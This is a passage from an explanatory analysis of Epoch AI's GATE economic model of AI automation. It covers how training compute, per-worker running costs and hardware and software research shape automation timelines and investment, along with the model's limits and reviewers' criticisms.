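Varying the timescale over its range of 1 to 4 years changes the multiple for a yearly doubling from 3.7 to 38. At that growth rate, the timescale changes the cost of an AI worker about tenfold, as much as a tenfold error in compute per worker would.

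The default looks steep for the present market. Sales of AI computing power have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, but buyers haven't paid 14 times the normal price. The default may suit an economy that suddenly wants to spend a large part of its output on chips.

Total computing is also limited to $2\times10^{38}$ FLOP a year, which Epoch AI calculates from how much heat the Earth could get rid of. This limit is ten orders of magnitude above the computing power available for running AI in 2025, so it hardly affects the path to automation.

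### Which tasks AI can do, and at what cost

As in Davidson's model, effective training compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Below a threshold, the share stays at 10 percent. Above it, the share is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

until it reaches 1, where $C$ is the training compute so far, $T$ the training requirement for full automation and $\Delta$ the gap in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI sets $T$ at $10^{36.5}$ FLOP, with a range from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$, using Cotra's biological anchors. The gap is 55 percent of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to full automation, or about six orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore automates another 15 percent of tasks.

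Developers can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute by running AI for longer, so AI can first do every task after a training run of $10^{34}$ FLOP. At 2025 prices, chips that could complete this run in a year would cost about $10^{16}$ dollars, or 90 years of world output. Hardware and software together would have to become about a thousand times more efficient to lower that cost to \$10 trillion. If research spending stays constant, the equations give ten-year gains of 11-fold from hardware and 30- to 60-fold from software, depending on whether the initial software growth of 70 percent compounds yearly or continuously.

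Compute per worker depends on the task. If $i$ runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest, one worker needs

$$R_i = \max\left(1,\frac{C_i}{C_T}\right)^{m} \times 10^{\gamma_0+\gamma_1 i}$$

effective FLOP a year, where $C_i$ is the training compute that task $i$ calls for, $C_T$ is the largest training run and $m$ is 2. With $\gamma_0 = 15$, the easiest task takes $10^{15}$ FLOP a year, roughly what a computer needs to read printed characters at 20 a second. With $\gamma_1 = 9$, the hardest takes $10^{24}$, which is Carlsmith's brain estimate plus one to two orders of magnitude.

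If every task had the same number of workers, the average compute per worker would be $4.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP a year, or $1.5\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and the hardest tenth of tasks would use 87 percent of the total. That average is close to the usual figure for the brain, and the chips to supply it would cost \$48,000 per worker at 2025 prices. According to Epoch AI, each of the two exponents could be off by 2 in either direction, so the hardest task could take anywhere from $10^{20}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP a year, a wider range than Carlsmith's for the brain.

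The first factor in the formula, which can reach 100,000, is a penalty for tasks that developers have not yet trained AI to do efficiently. When AI first becomes able to do the hardest task, running one AI worker on it would take $10^{29}$ FLOP a year, ten times all the computing power available for running AI in 2025. The share $f$ therefore includes tasks that AI could do but people would still do more cheaply.

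### If every AI worker costs ten times as much to run

Raising $\gamma_0$ by one multiplies compute per worker by ten on every task. This doesn't change which tasks a given amount of training compute automates, but the same chips support a tenth as many workers on each automated task. The consequences described here follow from the equations, not from runs of the model.

At the default training requirement, a tenfold rise in compute per worker hardly changes the date of full automation. Chips that could complete a training run of $10^{36.5}$ FLOP in a year could run 65 trillion AI workers at the average compute per worker, or about 18,000 for every person in the world's labour force. A tenth of that is still plenty, as in Davidson's model. But if the training requirement is $10^{33}$ FLOP, at the bottom of its range, the same calculation gives about six AI workers per person in the labour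 force, or 0.6 if each AI worker needs ten times as much compute.

The planner's response is less obvious. While AI workers are few and do the same tasks as people, each adds about as much output as one more person. A dollar spent on running them then returns a tenth as much, so the planner has less reason to buy chips. Once AI does the automated tasks alone, let $s$ be the share of labour costs that goes to those tasks. With capital constant, a 1 percent rise in compute per worker changes the return on additional compute by

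$$0.65 - 1.3\,s \ \text{ percent}$$

When AI workers cost more to run, the return on chips falls if automated tasks account for more than half of labour costs and rises if they account for less. In the second case, AI labour is so abundant that more of it adds little, and higher running costs make it scarcer, which raises the value of adding more. A planner could therefore respond to the higher costs by spending more on chips. RAND's simulation can't show this because its investment share doesn't respond to changing conditions.

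The planner can also offset the higher compute requirement with larger training runs and better software. For tasks that still carry the penalty, a training run 3.2 times as large cancels a tenfold rise in the compute needed to run AI, so the planner would shift some compute from running AI to training it. Better software also cancels the rise, because GATE measures requirements in effective FLOP. With software research spending at its starting level, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes four to six years.

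A higher $\gamma_0$ changes growth and investment more than it changes the date of full automation. It reduces growth most when AI workers are scarce and again after full automation, as in the worked example on bottlenecks. Raising $\gamma_1$ by one instead has almost the same effect on the total compute required, because the hardest tasks then need ten times as much compute.

### If training takes more compute, or chips improve more slowly

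A tenfold higher training requirement mainly delays the date when it is met. Training compute must grow by 8.3 orders of magnitude to reach $10^{34}$ FLOP from the largest run at the start of 2025. If that takes between ten and twenty years at a steady pace, one more order of magnitude adds 1.2 to 2.4 years. The full range for the requirement spans eight orders of magnitude, which would take 10 to 19 years to cover at the same pace.

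Because GATE defines the gap as a fraction of the distance to full automation, a higher compute requirement also widens the gap. Automation then needs only half an order of magnitude more compute to rise above the initial 10 percent, while full automation needs a whole order of magnitude more. The planner invests somewhat less early on because the reward is further off. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a delay of 2.4 years lowers the value of that reward by 11 percent, not counting any change in how rich people will be by then.

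Lower returns to hardware research or a lower ceiling have less effect on the date. If reaching $10^{34}$ FLOP takes twenty years, reducing the returns from 5.2 to 1.8 adds about four months, and a ceiling 100 times lower adds about six months, assuming research spending stays the same. A planner facing lower returns might shift spending from research to chips, or from chips to research if it badly needs the progress, so the split of investment probably changes more than the date does.

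The ceilings also do little to limit growth after full automation. The hardware for an average AI worker would cost less than a hundredth of a cent with both ceilings at their defaults, and only about 50 cents with both at the low ends of their ranges. Chips would be so cheap that growth would depend on how fast the economy could build everything else.

### What the published runs give

With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, nearly \$20 trillion a year, as Epoch AI reported when it released *GATE*. That is about 80 times the rate at which companies were buying AI chips at the end of 2025. During automation, annual growth is between 6 and 60 percent, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast episode about the model, singled out the default forecast of 23 percent growth in the world economy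 in 2027.

Much of that investment pays for getting chips quickly. Suppose the planner spent all \$20 trillion on chips when the existing stock was worth \$100 billion. By the cost equation above, it would receive chips with a normal price of about \$270 billion, and the other 99 percent of the money would go to adjustment costs. The \$20 trillion therefore reflects how much a perfectly informed planner would pay to build quickly more than how much hardware automation needs.

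Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* estimates that the optimal investment for 2025 is \$25 trillion and takes this as a sign that the world could be investing far too little. But the estimate assumes a planner who knows that AI will eventually do every task and who collects all the benefits, while real investors lack that certainty and collect only some of the benefits. Epoch AI also calls the immediate jump to 20 percent unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

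Some results cover other settings:

| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Modest returns to hardware and software research | Enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades |
| Planner unsure how many tasks AI can do | Over a fifth of output still goes to AI |
| Some tasks never automated | Similar path, if AI can do a large enough share |
| Displaced workers cannot change tasks | Typically a modest effect on the path of growth |

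The second result comes from Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. In that version, the planner starts with probabilities for several maximum shares of automated tasks and rules each one out as AI passes it. In the documentation's example, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI can do at most half of tasks, a 30 percent chance that the limit is 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes half, the documentation puts the remaining chances at 55 and 45 percent, whereas the paper's formula gives 60 and 40. Either way, doubt can delay investment, but AI always eventually reaches the highest share that the planner considered possible.

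Another option represents the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. It divides research spending by a "wedge", 8 by default, before calculating how much progress the spending brings. Since crowding already makes extra money so ineffective, this slows hardware progress by only 25 percent. (The formula that Epoch AI prints for the marginal return leaves out a factor of one-eighth. Taken literally, it would make research look six times more rewarding, the opposite of what the option is for.)

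### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI has not published a full ranking of GATE's inputs, though its documentation mentions a planned sensitivity analysis. The documentation lists the inputs that have mattered most in Epoch AI's experience: the training requirement, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. The list does not include compute per worker.

The first two also lead Davidson's ranking, but this is weak confirmation because the two models share assumptions. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) points out that both take the training requirement from biological anchors. Both also use the idea of a gap and the same estimate of hardware returns. If Cotra's range is too wide, both rankings give the training requirement too much weight.

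The calculations above suggest that crowding, adjustment costs and $\eta$ belong on the list too. Lower hardware returns changed price-performance by a factor of 1.4 over twenty years with research spending constant, while crowding changed it by a factor of about 60 with ten times the spending. The returns could still matter more in full runs, where spending rises over time. Software returns could also matter more than hardware returns, because software initially improves faster.

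Small differences between runs of GATE could come from the solver instead of the inputs, so a sensitivity analysis would also have to account for errors in the solutions. The program starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, adjusting five choices a year for 160 years, and it can stop before it finds the best plan. Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. The program also represents AI's tasks by only 20 points, so about two of them account for most of the cost of running AI.

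### Limits and outside criticism

*GATE* lists many of its own limitations. A single planner replaces competing companies, so the model has no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. It assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which probably makes its projected growth too low, and that training data never runs out, which may make automation arrive too early. It also assumes that AI can do physical work without robots or other extra equipment, so it understates the cost of that labour.

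The single measure of effective compute also doesn't capture the time it takes to move data between chips. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph on this delay, which could severely limit training runs beyond $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP. Even if software reaches its default ceiling of 10,000 times today's efficiency, a run of $10^{34}$ effective FLOP takes $10^{30}$ actual FLOP, which is well within that range.

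Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks how people and AI work together will change over the period it covers, and that this could alter its predictions significantly. GATE uses a single constant, $\rho$, throughout to describe how easily tasks substitute for one another. He accepts a planner as a reasonable starting point but says it somewhat restricts the analysis of policy. He thinks adding features such as taxes or subsidies on investment is very important. The paper acknowledges both points and leaves market versions to later work. The wedge on research is a first step in that direction.

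Greenblatt, another reviewer, objects that GATE leaves out the computing used for research experiments, which he thinks is more than that used for either training or useful work. He suspected that no choice of parameters could fix his disagreements with the model, but he was unsure, partly because he had trouble with the website. Software research in GATE depends on money alone, and Epoch AI's starting figure of \$5 billion a year covers only researchers' pay. If experiments need chips, slower hardware progress also slows software progress, as in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, and GATE underestimates the effect of a slower hardware trend.

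Some critics want more bottlenecks in the model. Epoch AI replies that adding them until growth looks normal risks forcing the model to give the answer one wanted. That is a fair reply for bottlenecks nobody can measure, but the need for experiments and robots can be measured. Epoch AI has become more inclined to expect explosive growth in a wide range of scenarios, though it says GATE still needs to be calibrated to real-world data.

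### Models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids many of GATE's parameters by measuring the feedback directly, as the gain in research productivity for each point on a capability index. Hardware prices and compute per worker affect that gain but don't appear separately in the condition for sustained acceleration, so the paper can't rank their importance. Tadepalli treats compute per worker in AI research separately, and in that analysis the rate at which it falls matters more than any bottleneck between tasks. In GATE, that rate depends on software returns, which are on Epoch AI's list, and on the software ceiling, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

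Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses GATE and Davidson's model as benchmarks for its most extreme scenario, so agreement among the three is not independent evidence about growth. Changing the training requirement would shift both benchmarks at once.
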